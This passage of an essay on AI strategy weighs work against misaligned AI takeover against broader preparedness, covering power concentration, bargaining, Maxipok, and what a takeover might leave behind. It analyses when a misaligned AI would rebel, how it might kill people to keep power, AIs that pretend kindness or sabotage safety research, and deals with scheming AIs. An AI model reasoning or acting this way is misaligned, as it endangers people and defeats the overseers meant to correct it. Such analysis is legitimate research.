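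If gradual disempowerment doesn't count as takeover, then people could lose control of the future without a takeover, and the mootness claim gives no reason to discount work on preventing that. Supporters of the claim would be inconsistent if they included gradual disempowerment when estimating the chance of takeover but ignored it when choosing projects. If someone puts that chance at 20 percent, and a quarter of it comes from gradual disempowerment, research on detecting deceptive models can address at most 15 of the 20 percentage points.

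If an intelligence explosion produces a system that can seize power within months, the gradual process won't have time to finish. But that process could still make the seizure easier, because an AI that already manages a country's power grid doesn't have to capture it.

### When remedies conflict

Some measures against takeover make other dangers worse. The clearest case is merging all advanced AI development into a single project. Its managers could delay a model without losing to a competitor, but whoever controlled the project would have no rival of equal power. OpenAI's leaders acknowledge both concerns in *People must remain in control of the future*, which says competition helps prevent a concentration of power and also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei's proposal raises a milder version of the problem. A government that can block any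 training run can more easily stop a dangerous one, but a president could abuse that power to control the AI companies.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, make it harder for one company to dominate, but nobody can recall them. In the summer of 2026, a public letter supported such models. Anthropic didn't sign it and published its own position three days later (Willison, 2026). Amodei warned that people could use AI models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, though the company said it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

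Having more developers also raises the chance that one of them makes a serious mistake. If each has an independent 2 percent chance of releasing a dangerously misaligned system, the chance that at least one of ten does so is about 18 percent. The chance of takeover would not rise as much, because the other nine developers, with equally capable AI, might be able to contain the mistake. That depends on whether attack is easier than defence, which nobody knows for AI at this level.

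Rights for AI systems could also raise or lower the chance of takeover. Suppose a misaligned AI values total control at 100, and both its current position and a failed rebellion at zero. It has a reason to rebel at any chance of success. If people let it own property and promise not to delete it, and it values that life at 60, it should rebel only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. But property and legal standing could also help a rebellion succeed. If they raised the chance from 40 to 70 percent, rebelling would still be the AI's better choice. Katja Grace's argument that one clever AI is no match for humanity relied partly on people denying it money and legal rights.

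The arrangement works best with an AI that wants modest things. If it values a comfortable existence at only 1 on the same scale, a 2 percent chance of total control would be enough to tempt it.

### Choosing projects by their effect on takeover

Someone who holds the takeover-first view can accept all these causal links. The links change which projects help prevent takeover, but they don't make preventing it less important. On this view, people should judge work on rivalry, public reasoning or jobs only by how much it lowers the chance of takeover, and compare it with alignment research on that basis.

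Indirect projects often do badly in that comparison because several things have to go right. Suppose wage insurance has a 30 percent chance of making politics noticeably calmer, calmer politics has a 20 percent chance of producing a better AI law, and the law would lower the chance of takeover by 2 percentage points. The expected reduction is 0.12 percentage points. A national programme would cost billions of dollars, and the same money might reduce the risk far more if spent on alignment research. So the causal links alone don't justify all of broad preparedness.

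Some projects do well on either approach. Amodei wants every leading company to have evaluators with the same access as employees. Such evaluators could catch a model that hides its aims, or an executive who is secretly making a model loyal to one person.

The approaches can disagree about whether to merge AI companies into a single national project. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends keeping the best AI available to many parties, both within and across countries. Suppose that under this arrangement the chance of AI takeover is 20 percent, and the chance of human takeover, if AI doesn't take over, is 5 percent. Suppose also that a merger would change both to 15 percent, even after allowing for the loss of outside checks. Someone who counts only AI takeover should support the merger. But the chance of avoiding both kinds of takeover would fall from 76 percent (0.8 × 0.95)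 to about 72 percent (0.85 × 0.85), so someone who considers them equally bad should oppose it.

If a future under a human dictatorship would keep half its value, the merger comes out slightly ahead, by 78.6 to 78. So the decision depends on how bad dictatorship would be, which someone who counts only AI takeover would leave out.

A compromise might beat both plans. Suppose having several companies under strict common rules meant a 16 percent chance of AI takeover and a 6 percent chance of human takeover. The chance of avoiding both would be 79 percent. Someone who counted only AI takeover would still choose the merger, accepting a much higher chance of human takeover to lower the chance of AI takeover by one percentage point.

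## If superintelligence is aligned, can the other problems be left to it?

Unless takeover is close to certain, the case against broad preparedness depends on the delegation claim that people can use an aligned superintelligence to solve the other problems.

Some problems can be left to an aligned superintelligence. If AI will soon make drug discovery a hundred times faster, it could repeat a laboratory's next three years of work without AI in 11 days, though that work could help patients in the meantime. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses drug discovery as its example of work that people should put off. It also says there is limited value in preparing now for technology that can reshape people's preferences, because this will probably arrive late, but that at least a few people should become experts in case the technology affects other problems.

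A drug works just as well if someone discovers it later, and its discovery takes power from nobody. Many political solutions require someone to give up power, and the chance to get their agreement can pass. A government that would accept limits on its power today may refuse them in five years, however well a superintelligence drafts them.

Sometimes people can postpone a problem until AI can help solve it. For example, countries could agree that nobody will send probes to settle other star systems without wide approval, which would leave time to work out with a superintelligence how to share those systems. But they would have to reach that agreement before the first probes left, so even leaving the problem to AI would take some early work.

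### Opportunities that close early

Rules that countries make now may still apply when superintelligence arrives. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many armed drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant one has been in force for nearly 60 years, almost unchanged. If the next lasted half as long, it would be in force until 2057. Even if a superintelligence wrote a better treaty, countries that benefited from the old one would have little reason to sign it.

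The old treaty may have lasted partly because hardly anyone could make money in space. Countries might abandon its successor once asteroids and other planets become valuable. Moorhouse himself says in *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that we shouldn't expect binding space treaties to hold, though he thinks other policies could help. So precedent is a fairly weak reason for early work on space. It is a stronger reason for early work on weapons, because a country that has already built a large drone army is hard to persuade to give it up.

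Institutions can also take years to build or change, and more intelligence won't always speed them up. In 2020 the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A superintelligence could have analysed the trial in seconds, but it would still have had to wait for the meeting. If technology advanced ten times as fast, a month's delay would matter about as much as a ten-month delay does today.

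Replacing the people in charge may be the slowest part. Presidents and chief executives usually serve for years, so whoever holds these jobs when superintelligence arrives will probably make many of the most important decisions about it. Voters and company boards can influence who that will be beforehand. Afterwards, a superintelligence that takes orders from a bad leader can't be relied on to help remove that leader.

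### Bargaining before anyone knows who will win

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will benefit from breaking them. Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence, and the one that is behind has a 20 percent chance of winning. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20 percent chance of controlling everything. The expected share is the same, but a fifth of a world made rich by superintelligence would be enough to keep a country's people safe and wealthy, and the other four-fifths would add much less.

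Suppose each country values a share of the world at the square root of that share. The country that is behind values a sure 20 percent at √0.2, or about 0.45, and a 20 percent chance of everything at 0.2. Its rival values a sure 80 percent at about 0.89, and an 80 percent chance of everything at 0.8. Both would gain from a fixed 80–20 split, so both should accept it. But once the rival has won, it can take everything, which it values at 1. Keeping the agreement would then leave it 0.11 worse off, and the loser would have nothing to offer in return.

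The deal depends on neither country being too confident of winning. With these values, a country that thinks it will win with probability *p* needs a share of at least *p*². If each country thinks it has a 60 percent chance, each needs at least 36 percent of the world, so they can still agree even though they can't both be right. If each thinks it has an 80 percent chance, each needs at least 64 percent, and no deal is possible.

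Whether a country would prefer a guaranteed share also depends on its aims. A government that wanted to spread its ideology to as many planets as possible might value a fifth of the universe exactly one-fifth as much as the whole. It would then have no reason to prefer a guaranteed fifth to a one-in-five chance of everything, though it might still want to avoid a war.

Enforcement is a more serious problem, since a country with the only superintelligence could ignore its promises. MacAskill and Moorhouse say the countries could bind themselves "in principle at least". One way might be for each country to train its AI to uphold the agreement and let the other side verify the training. AI might eventually make such checks possible without exposing military secrets, but by then it might already be clear which country will win.

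Similar bargains within a country look more promising, because the country already has courts and police to enforce them. Almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no small group should be able to seize the government. Once people know that they stand to gain the most from AI, they will have more reason to resist such limits.

### Who gets the help, and do they take it?

People who plan to ask a superintelligence for help later assume they will be allowed to use it. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off every customer. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government seemed worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. Moon (2026) reported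 in *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* that access would return from July 1.

The interruption lasted less than three weeks and didn't affect Anthropic's other models. It shows that a few officials can take the best AI away from everyone else in an evening, though it isn't evidence that the government wanted that AI for itself. With a superintelligence, officials might have stronger reasons to restrict access, and fewer people might be able to object.

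The people who do have access may not want good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials can already listen to impartial experts but often choose advisers for their loyalty or ideology. A president could ask a superintelligence how to win the next election and never ask how to reduce poverty. The AI might also flatter its users. Early work could help by setting standards for how AI advisers behave and giving officials time to learn which ones to trust.

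Someone also has to decide whose instructions an aligned AI will follow. Suppose a developer tells an AI to uphold the US Constitution and obey the president, and the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional. The AI needs a rule for how sure it must be before it refuses. If the rule requires near certainty, the president can exploit any doubtful case, but a lower threshold would let the AI overrule an elected leader on a disputed point of law. A superintelligence could suggest a better rule, but the president might be the one who decides whether to adopt it.

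Safety researchers sometimes argue that there's no use deciding what AI should be aligned with until someone can align it with anything. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that a good target isn't enough, but say it still matters. They suggest training AI to refuse to help with extreme grabs for power, even legal ones. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* argues for obedient superintelligence instead, but acknowledges that risks would remain even if researchers learned how to build it. An obvious one is that the wrong person could give the orders.

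### Would a secure ruler be generous?

Seth Herd, who works on alignment, is unusually hopeful about what a single person would do with an obedient superintelligence. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), he argues that past rulers did terrible things largely because they were afraid, short of resources or badly informed. For example, a Soviet party chief assured Khrushchev that his region could triple its meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that production later collapsed. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have honest advice and no rivals to fear. Generosity would also require very little sacrifice, since the ruler could make everyone rich and still keep most of a galaxy.

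Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 percent if one powerful person gains such control, and the chance that the person would be truly horrible at 1 to 10 percent. He repeatedly says he is very unsure of these numbers, and he would prefer that nobody build such a system until people have better plans. He argues for concentrated power mainly because the alternative looks worse. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he concluded that a few governments with a superintelligence each could probably coexist for a while, but not indefinitely.

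In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or...* (2026), Herd and the pseudonymous writer cousin_it debate how a ruler with a superintelligence would treat people. cousin_it notes that King Leopold II treated Belgians well but ruled the Congolese horrifically, and thinks the main difference was how much power he had over each group. Herd replies that Leopold wanted rubber, whereas a ruler with a superintelligence wouldn't need to exploit anyone. But rulers can also harm people who are in their way, as the early United States did to Native Americans, whose labour it didn't need.

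cousin_it also doubts that rulers would accept honest advice. They have always liked yes-men, and the US government has already demanded that Anthropic's AI not restrict it. A reader of the debate adds that comfort can make people complacent. If a three-year-old got everything it asked for and never faced a difficulty, it might not grow into a wise adult. Herd thinks a ruler would have to request flattery deliberately, and that most people who felt secure would rather hear the truth. Nobody has ever had this much power, so both sides are relying on loose comparisons.

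Even if Herd is right, his argument gives limited support to the delegation claim. He calls an outcome good if the people living in it, and many thoughtful people today, would approve of it. A ruler could make everyone else richer than anyone now alive by giving them 1 percent of the universe's resources, and then waste the other 99 percent. Most people would be delighted, but the future might still be worth only a small fraction of what it could have been. Herd also thinks it matters a great deal who the ruler is, and he suggests putting a lot of effort into the 2028 US presidential election, which is preparation for something other than misalignment.

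### Are surviving futures all about equally good?

Leaving the other problems to an aligned superintelligence would be safer if it hardly mattered who controlled it. Perhaps all civilisations that avoid catastrophe will eventually reach futures that are about equally good. Nick Bostrom's Maxipok rule, to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, makes the most sense on that assumption.

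Existential catastrophe includes anything that permanently and drastically limits what humanity could become, even if it kills no one. A global totalitarian regime that never ends would be an example. Maxipok therefore gives people a reason to prevent the worst human takeovers too, so it doesn't imply the takeover-first view on its own.

Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue that Maxipok leaves out another way to improve the future. They compare each action with a baseline in which people waste the same time or money. P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid it, much like survival and flourishing in the earlier model. If P₀ and K₀ are the baseline values and P₁ and K₁ are the values after the action, the action changes the expected value of the future by:

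(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

The first part is the action's existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe more or less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making a future without catastrophe better or worse.

Their main example is whether to form a strong world government. Terrorists have weapons that could kill everyone, and the government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero. But it would also permanently reduce cultural diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5 percent less valuable. If a future in which humanity survives without the government is worth 100 (K₀), the existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. Forming the government therefore lowers the expected value of the future by 4, but following Maxipok would mean forming it.

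The government would be worthwhile if it removed a risk greater than 5 percent. Adding a separate 20 percent chance of AI takeover wouldn't change that threshold. It would shrink both the government's benefit and its harm by a fifth, so the government would still be a mistake, with a net loss of 3.2 points instead of 4.

Maxipok is a reliable guide only if the actions with the best overall effects are also among the best at preventing catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi state this condition more precisely for the decisions that matter most to the long-term future, requiring that an action that achieves, say, 90 percent of the greatest possible overall impact also achieve something like 88 percent of the greatest possible existential impact.

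They think the main defence of Maxipok is an assumption they call Dichotomy. Under this assumption, the difference humans and their successors make to the value of the universe will almost certainly fall into one of two clusters, one near zero and one very high, and nothing people do can move it outside them. Maxipok follows if people can also change the odds of ending up in each cluster, and if differences within a cluster are tiny compared with the gap between the two. An action such as forming the world government could then hardly lower the value of a surviving future.

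### Three arguments for Dichotomy

One argument, suggested by Bostrom, is that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible path over time. If any society good enough to achieve 1 percent of the possible value would go on to achieve 90 percent, few futures would end up between those two figures.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might discover what is morally right and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded by them. They also consider a more careful version of the argument, based on how people spend money as they get richer. Suppose someone's satisfaction is √x + 0.001y, where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on moral causes. That person will spend only on themselves until x reaches 250,000, because up to that point another unit of selfish spending adds more satisfaction than another unit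 of moral spending. With a fortune of a billion, they would give 99.975 percent of it to moral causes. So if everyone becomes extremely rich, even a faint desire to do good could lead people to spend most of the world's resources on moral causes.

But some selfish desires don't fade with wealth. A person might want to live as long as possible or collect star systems. People can also be mistaken about what is good and spend their wealth on endless temples. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the paper, thinks people who want to do whatever is right will tend to agree once they share their evidence. This gives some reason to expect agreement, but only among people who care more about being right than about their current cause. Shared evidence won't persuade someone who simply wants to help chickens to help cows instead.

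Another argument is that there may be a limit to how good a future can be. If 100 billion people were living wonderful, free lives on a restored Earth and beyond, few of us would trade that future for a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction and a 0.1 percent chance of something better. If such a future is already close to the limit, many different civilisations could reach it.

The limit would have to be low enough that most surviving civilisations approach it, but high enough that today's world hasn't already. MacAskill and Assadi also think that suffering has no such limit. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Some bad futures could then be far worse than others, and preventing the worst could matter more than ensuring survival. The commenter doubts that many future lives would be worse than death, since people could end them, but this argument is weaker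 for beings whose owners don't let them end their lives.

The last argument is that the best use of resources may be vastly better than almost any other. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical best use "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, for instance, valorium would be whatever produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilisation would probably get less than a thousandth of the possible value unless it aimed for valorium.

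Some people report experiences far better than their ordinary lives. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss before his epileptic seizures could be worth ten years of life. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But most people would probably choose ten years as good as their best moments over three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years of feeling nothing in particular. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, so this preference suggests that the best possible experience isn't a thousand times better than the best experiences people have now. Human brains evolved for survival rather than happiness, though, and other minds might be capable of far better experiences.

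MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this argument, but they don't think it would establish Dichotomy even if its premise were true. If people who made valorium owned half the universe and people who didn't owned the other half, the future would have about half its possible value. Giving the first group slightly more power would then improve the future slightly, without preventing any catastrophe. The commenter replies that if thousands of groups divided up space, their differences would average out, so the total would be hard to change. This reply is weaker if one country's or company's values spread to many of those groups, because changing those values early would change the average.

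Uncertainty also counts against relying on Dichotomy. Someone who gives it a 50 percent chance of being true should still give trajectory work about half the weight it would have if Dichotomy were false, unless the stakes are much higher when Dichotomy is true. But giving theories extra weight just because they imply higher stakes would let the most extreme theory settle almost every decision.

Another commenter objects that Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, so a few counterexamples don't refute it. They find a weaker version of Dichotomy more plausible, in which most ways of locking in a worse future would destroy over 90 percent of the future's value and so count as existential catastrophes. That version could support Maxipok, but it would make the takeover-first view harder to defend, because preventing existential catastrophe would then include making good decisions about political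 power, space and the rights of digital beings.

*Beyond Maxipok* roughly accepts that futures fall into clusters but argues that survival isn't enough. A great future requires people to get many decisions right, which they are very unlikely to do by chance. They would need what the post calls good reflective governance, a way of making decisions that keeps finding and correcting its own mistakes. Without it, people might avoid every catastrophe and still end up with a future that is fine but worth very little compared with a great one.

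### The case for waiting

Some of this work should be easier once people understand alignment. If researchers learn how to make AI obedient but not how to give it good values, detailed plans for an AI that weighs moral principles will be of little use. Better AI could also help with the work. A participant in the discussion thread with Moorhouse tentatively estimates that a pause in AI development could be ten times as useful for these problems if it came when AI was capable enough to help solve them. This participant would prefer an international pause in two years to one now.

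Another participant argues that AI may be worse at philosophy and long-term strategy than at other things, because training works best with plenty of data or quick feedback. AI could even slow progress in these subjects by producing bad arguments that sound convincing. The first participant replies that philosophy needs no slow experiments, so AI that was good at philosophy could speed it up more than AI speeds up science. AI's success in mathematics doesn't settle the matter, because people can't check a plan for the next thousand years the way they can check a proof.

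Early work can also make mistakes permanent. If a treaty signed in 2027 would last 60 years, so would a bad one. *Beyond Maxipok* warns against committing to any particular form of reflective governance yet, because nobody knows everything such governance needs. It treats leaving something out as a bigger risk than including too much, since a good process could later discard what it didn't need. MacAskill said for similar reasons in an interview with Robert Wiblin that people should aim for "viatopia", a good way station from which they could work out where to go next. He pointed out that philosophers' utopias soon start to look dystopian.

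This is a good reason not to write a constitution for the galaxy now, but it doesn't count against all early work. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that treaties on space and digital rights should expire unless countries renew them, and that countries should temporarily ban anyone from claiming resources beyond Earth. These measures would keep choices open until people knew more. *AI strategy given the need for good reflection* also gives higher priority to AI that helps people cooperate and think well, which would be useful whatever they decided.

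### Will the effects last?

Preparing early would also matter less if its effects eventually disappeared. Empires fall and laws change, so a treaty that seems important now might make no difference in a million years. On this view, the only way to affect the distant future is to prevent an irreversible catastrophe.

This argument supports the takeover-first view less than it seems to. MacAskill and Assadi point out that if nothing short of the end of civilisation has lasting effects, people should just try to make sure that some civilisation that began with humans survives. An AI that killed everyone and spread through space would be such a civilisation. To explain why preventing AI takeover is so important, supporters of the takeover-first view have to accept that the values of whoever is in charge can affect the future for a very long time, in which case a human ruler's values could too.

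MacAskill and Assadi think some kind of lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. An AI that enforced a constitution could keep backups of itself in many places and compare its current goals with the originals. Countries might also keep whatever star systems they claimed first, if distance made attacks too difficult. A fairly brief advantage could be enough to lead to lock-in. A dictator who secured power for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and then get the AI needed to rule indefinitely.

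A commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubts that an AI's values would stay so steady, because it would keep learning and new evidence could change what its concepts meant. An AI ordered to protect "citizens" would eventually have to decide whether copies of human minds were citizens, and it couldn't find the answer by restoring an old backup. *Beyond Maxipok* is also sceptical of most attempts to shape events more than about a thousand years away, except for those concerning existential catastrophe and good reflective governance.

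Much of the case for preparing doesn't depend on effects that last this long. A dictatorship that collapsed after 300 years would still have ruled over about ten generations. Moorhouse says his priorities at Forethought rarely depend on the very distant future, because the same problems could matter enormously within our lifetimes.

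## Does anything still matter after a misaligned takeover?

Supporters of the mootness claim usually treat every AI takeover as equally bad. The survival and flourishing model did much the same by giving the future almost no value after a catastrophe. To drop that assumption, let *t* be the chance of takeover, F the value of a future without one, and A the average value of a future after one. The expected value of the future is then:

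(1 − t)F + tA

Raising A by one point adds *t* points to the total, while raising F by one point adds 1 − *t*. At a 20 percent chance of takeover, a point of F is worth four times as much as a point of A. At 90 percent, a point of A is worth nine times as much. So the people who think takeover is most likely have the most reason to care whether some takeovers would be less bad than others, unless they think nobody can affect how bad a takeover would be.

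### What a takeover could leave behind

MacAskill, in an online discussion titled *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), distinguished human extinction from total extinction, in which no intelligent life that originated on Earth survives. An AI that killed everyone and built its own civilisation would cause human extinction but not total extinction. The table divides the possibilities further, though some could happen together.

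| Outcome | What would remain | Earlier work that could still matter |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies, and the AI has no experiences | Nothing of value | Only work that helped people before the takeover |
| People survive without power | People living however the AI allows | Work that saved lives during the takeover or made the AI care about people |
| Several AIs share the world with humans | Some human influence, perhaps very little | Agreements with AIs, and some political work |
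| The AIs cause great suffering | A future worse than extinction | Work to prevent cruelty and threats |
| AIs live good lives | A civilisation worth something, even if people are dead | Work on what AIs value and how they treat each other |

A shared world counts as a takeover only if misaligned AIs have lasting control of it.

### Would the AI kill everyone?

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI seizes effectively all power, there is about a 25 percent chance of human extinction. He also guesses that about half of all people would die on average. Extinction accounts for about half of those expected deaths. In the cases where humanity survives, about 35 percent of people die on average.

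Many of the deaths would be side effects of the AI pursuing its goals. An AI that wanted as many factories and power plants as possible might boil the oceans with waste heat or take the Earth apart for materials. If it had all the power and no reason to spare people, everyone would die.

But Greenblatt thinks that sparing people by moving them into shelters would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space. Even a very slight wish to keep people alive might therefore be enough. He puts the chance of such a wish at about 85 percent, and the chance that it wouldn't be enough at about 20 percent. The AI might be in a hurry or racing other AIs, or it might never get round to sparing people, since people and organisations rarely act on their very smallest priorities. After some adjustments,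 he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity at about 25 percent, which includes a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

The AI might spare people because it picked up some concern for them in training, or because it wanted to trade. If it later met aliens who cared about humans, it could keep humans safe in exchange for something it wanted. In a more speculative version, called acausal trade, the AI never meets its trading partners. It spares humans because it predicts that a distant civilisation will, in return, do what the AI wants in that civilisation's part of the universe. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt attributed roughly 60 percent of his hope that the AI would spare people to trade and 40 percent to the AI's own concern.

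The resources needed to spare humanity look less trivial in absolute terms. MacAskill puts the number of stars that a civilisation from Earth could affect at about 10²². A billionth of that is ten trillion stars, or dozens of galaxies. One commenter compares the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, and so buys only peaches rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. An AI that slightly liked having humans around might always find something better to do with the resources. Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring. Even people who want to do as much good as possible probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

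Both kinds of preference make sense, and the 85 percent is hard to defend because nobody knows which a misaligned AI would have. A reader of Redwood Research's post sees at most a 10 to 15 percent chance that the AI would care even a little, for any of these reasons. Greenblatt himself later became somewhat more pessimistic and raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people to about 35 percent.

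The AI might also kill people to take or keep power. *But why would the AI kill us?* asks why it would leave "clever antagonists" behind it. People could fire missiles, sabotage its factories or build a rival AI. Greenblatt guesses that if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, such killing would claim about 25 percent of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. He points out that human coups usually kill few people. Commenters reply that people who stage coups want subjects to rule, while an AI with robots would not need any. But mass killing could provoke a stronger response, and an AI steadily gaining power might do better to wait until people could no longer threaten it. A weaker AI would have more reason to kill, because it would be less sure of winning.

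Greenblatt adds a 4 percent chance that the AI causes extinction because it actively wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, his estimates show that the claim "takeover means extinction" needs its own argument, even if the AI that seizes power wasn't built to value human life.

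### A little kindness might not help

Even if humans survived a misaligned takeover, their lives could be terrible. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI with millions of small preferences, one of which is for "free people getting what they want". They doubt this would lead to a small but happy human world.

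An AI that wanted to preserve humans might still leave them badly off, because its preferences could affect each other. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and the AI might edit humans to suit its other tastes. It could also interpret the preference for preserving humans in many ways. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might copy their minds into a computer and leave them alone, in which case whoever first learned to control the simulation would become its permanent dictator. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, and don't expect the AI to care even this much.

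*Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?* argues that it isn't, because it is possible in principle to build an AI that leads to an excellent future despite some errors in its design. But an AI that behaves well 95 percent of the time doesn't necessarily have 95 percent of the right values or give people 95 percent of a good future. It may behave well for reasons that stop applying once it can reshape the world.

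This is a strong objection to measuring alignment on a single scale, but a weaker argument that partial alignment will almost always be catastrophic, because we can't tell from a long list of bad interpretations how likely each one is. AI systems already understand much of what people mean by freedom and happiness. Greenblatt thinks respect for what existing beings want could arise fairly naturally, as it did in humans. A commenter replies that humans are only one example, and that if AI were likely to develop this respect, alignment would be mostly solved.

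Tom Davidson is more hopeful in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. He argues that developers reward AI for being kind and ethical far more consistently than evolution or society ever rewarded people, so even an AI that seeks power, as people do, could have some good values. The argument is less convincing if the AI only pretends to be kind, because the rewards might then teach it to pretend better.

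### Would the AI's own life be worth anything?

MacAskill thinks there is at least an 80 percent chance that many of the AIs would be conscious if AI took over. Greg Colbourn, another symposium participant, expects a single AI that isn't conscious and values nothing that humans value. He points out that AI shares no biology or evolutionary history with us. Fin Moorhouse replied that octopuses seem to be conscious, even though their last common ancestor with vertebrates was a simple worm. So either consciousness evolved more than once, or a very basic nervous system is enough for it. David Manheim, another participant, thinks developers may have good reasons to build AI without consciousness, since it could be simpler and more useful.

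The octopus example weakens the argument from ancestry, but octopuses still have nerves, so it doesn't show that a computer can be conscious. Even if the AIs were conscious, that wouldn't be enough to make the future good, because they might be miserable or might repeat one dull experience forever.

Yudkowsky and Soares think beings other than humans matter too. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they say they have "broad cosmopolitan values" but don't expect AI to fulfil them. So they could agree with MacAskill that a flourishing AI civilisation would be very valuable, and still think a takeover would almost certainly not produce one.

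### Shaping what a failed system would want

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues that work on AI's values could help even if AI takes over. An AI that cared somewhat about people might seize power without violence, leave them to govern a flourishing society on Earth, and use only the resources outside the solar system. Its values would also affect whether it filled space with worthless paperclips, simulations of its enemies being tortured, or AIs living good lives.

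Even if developers can't make an AI reliably obedient, they might be able to instil a rougher trait, such as not enjoying other beings' suffering, because it might be easier to instil. Researchers could train models on different data and test which traits survive in unfamiliar situations. They might find, for example, that models trained only on games where one side must lose become more spiteful than models that also learn to cooperate. As with alignment training, though, they couldn't test the most important case, which is an AI that actually has the power to take over.

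This work could also make takeover more likely. MacAskill warns that giving AI values of its own can conflict with making it accept correction. Suppose the chance of takeover is 20 percent and a future after takeover is worth nothing. If training AI to have better values would make that future worth a tenth as much as one without takeover, the training is worthwhile only if it raises the chance by less than about 2.2 percentage points. MacAskill also expects companies to have little interest in this work, because they want predictable models and aren't trying to improve futures in which people have lost power.

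### Preventing extreme suffering

Some takeovers could be worse than extinction. If several AIs with different aims gained power, one might threaten to torture people, or digital copies of them, to extort another AI that cared about people. That AI's concern for humans could therefore make them a target. Some researchers who study these dangers want AI to avoid spite and learn to settle conflicts without threats.

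Another proposal is "surrogate goals". Suppose an AI that cares about people also adopts a strong dislike of some harmless pattern of pebbles. An enemy can then threaten to make the pattern instead of threatening to hurt people. If the enemy carries out the threat, nobody suffers. This works only if the enemy believes the dislike is real, and if the AI keeps the dislike when it modifies itself or designs a successor.

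How much effort this deserves depends on how likely such futures are and how bad they would be. Suppose the chance of takeover is 20 percent, 1 percent of takeovers lead to a future as bad as a future without takeover would be good, and the rest leave nothing of value. Halving that 1 percent would then do as much good as lowering the chance of takeover by about 0.1 percentage points. If the bad futures were ten times as bad, it would do as much good as lowering the chance of takeover by about 1 percentage point.

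At the symposium, the AI researcher and grantmaker Tyler John said he gives this work low priority because he expects suffering to account for very little of how future beings use their resources. But he found it hard to dismiss the most extreme cases, since maximal suffering seems awful to him while maximal pleasure doesn't seem especially wonderful. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, thinks creating happy people doesn't in itself make the world better, but whoever exists should have a good life. On that view, preventing extreme suffering matters much more than ensuring the future has many inhabitants.

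### Making deals with AI

People might also bargain with a misaligned AI before it can take over. MacAskill told Wiblin that this would be very expensive if the AI valued each extra dollar as much as the last. If it had a 50 percent chance of seizing a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars, a deal would have to offer it at least $500 trillion not to try. He therefore suggests training AI to be risk-averse, so that it prefers a modest guaranteed payment to a chance of seizing everything.

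An AI would have to be very risk-averse to accept a modest payment instead of attempting a takeover. Suppose its satisfaction from *x* billion dollars is *x*/(*x* + 1), which rises quickly at first and never reaches 1. A guaranteed $1 billion is then worth about as much to it as a 50 percent chance of taking over the whole world economy, since both give it a satisfaction of about 0.5. But if the AI thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that people will pay, even a promise of the whole economy would be no better than rebelling. An AI with a 1 percent chance of taking over would accept a promise of about $20 million despite the same doubts.

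The AI has good reasons to doubt an offer from humans, because it can't sue anyone who breaks a promise and can't easily tell a real offer from a test. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. In return, the AI might show that it was misaligned, report security holes and stop sabotaging safety research.

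The proposal concerns AIs that secretly oppose their developers but have at most about a 1 percent chance of eventually gaining significant control of the future. It aims to stop later, more dangerous systems from taking over, so it does little for people if one of those systems succeeds. People might instead try to get an AI that could take over to promise to leave them the Earth. But the AI could ignore its promise after taking over, just as a country could after winning the race to superintelligence.

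### Few people work on this

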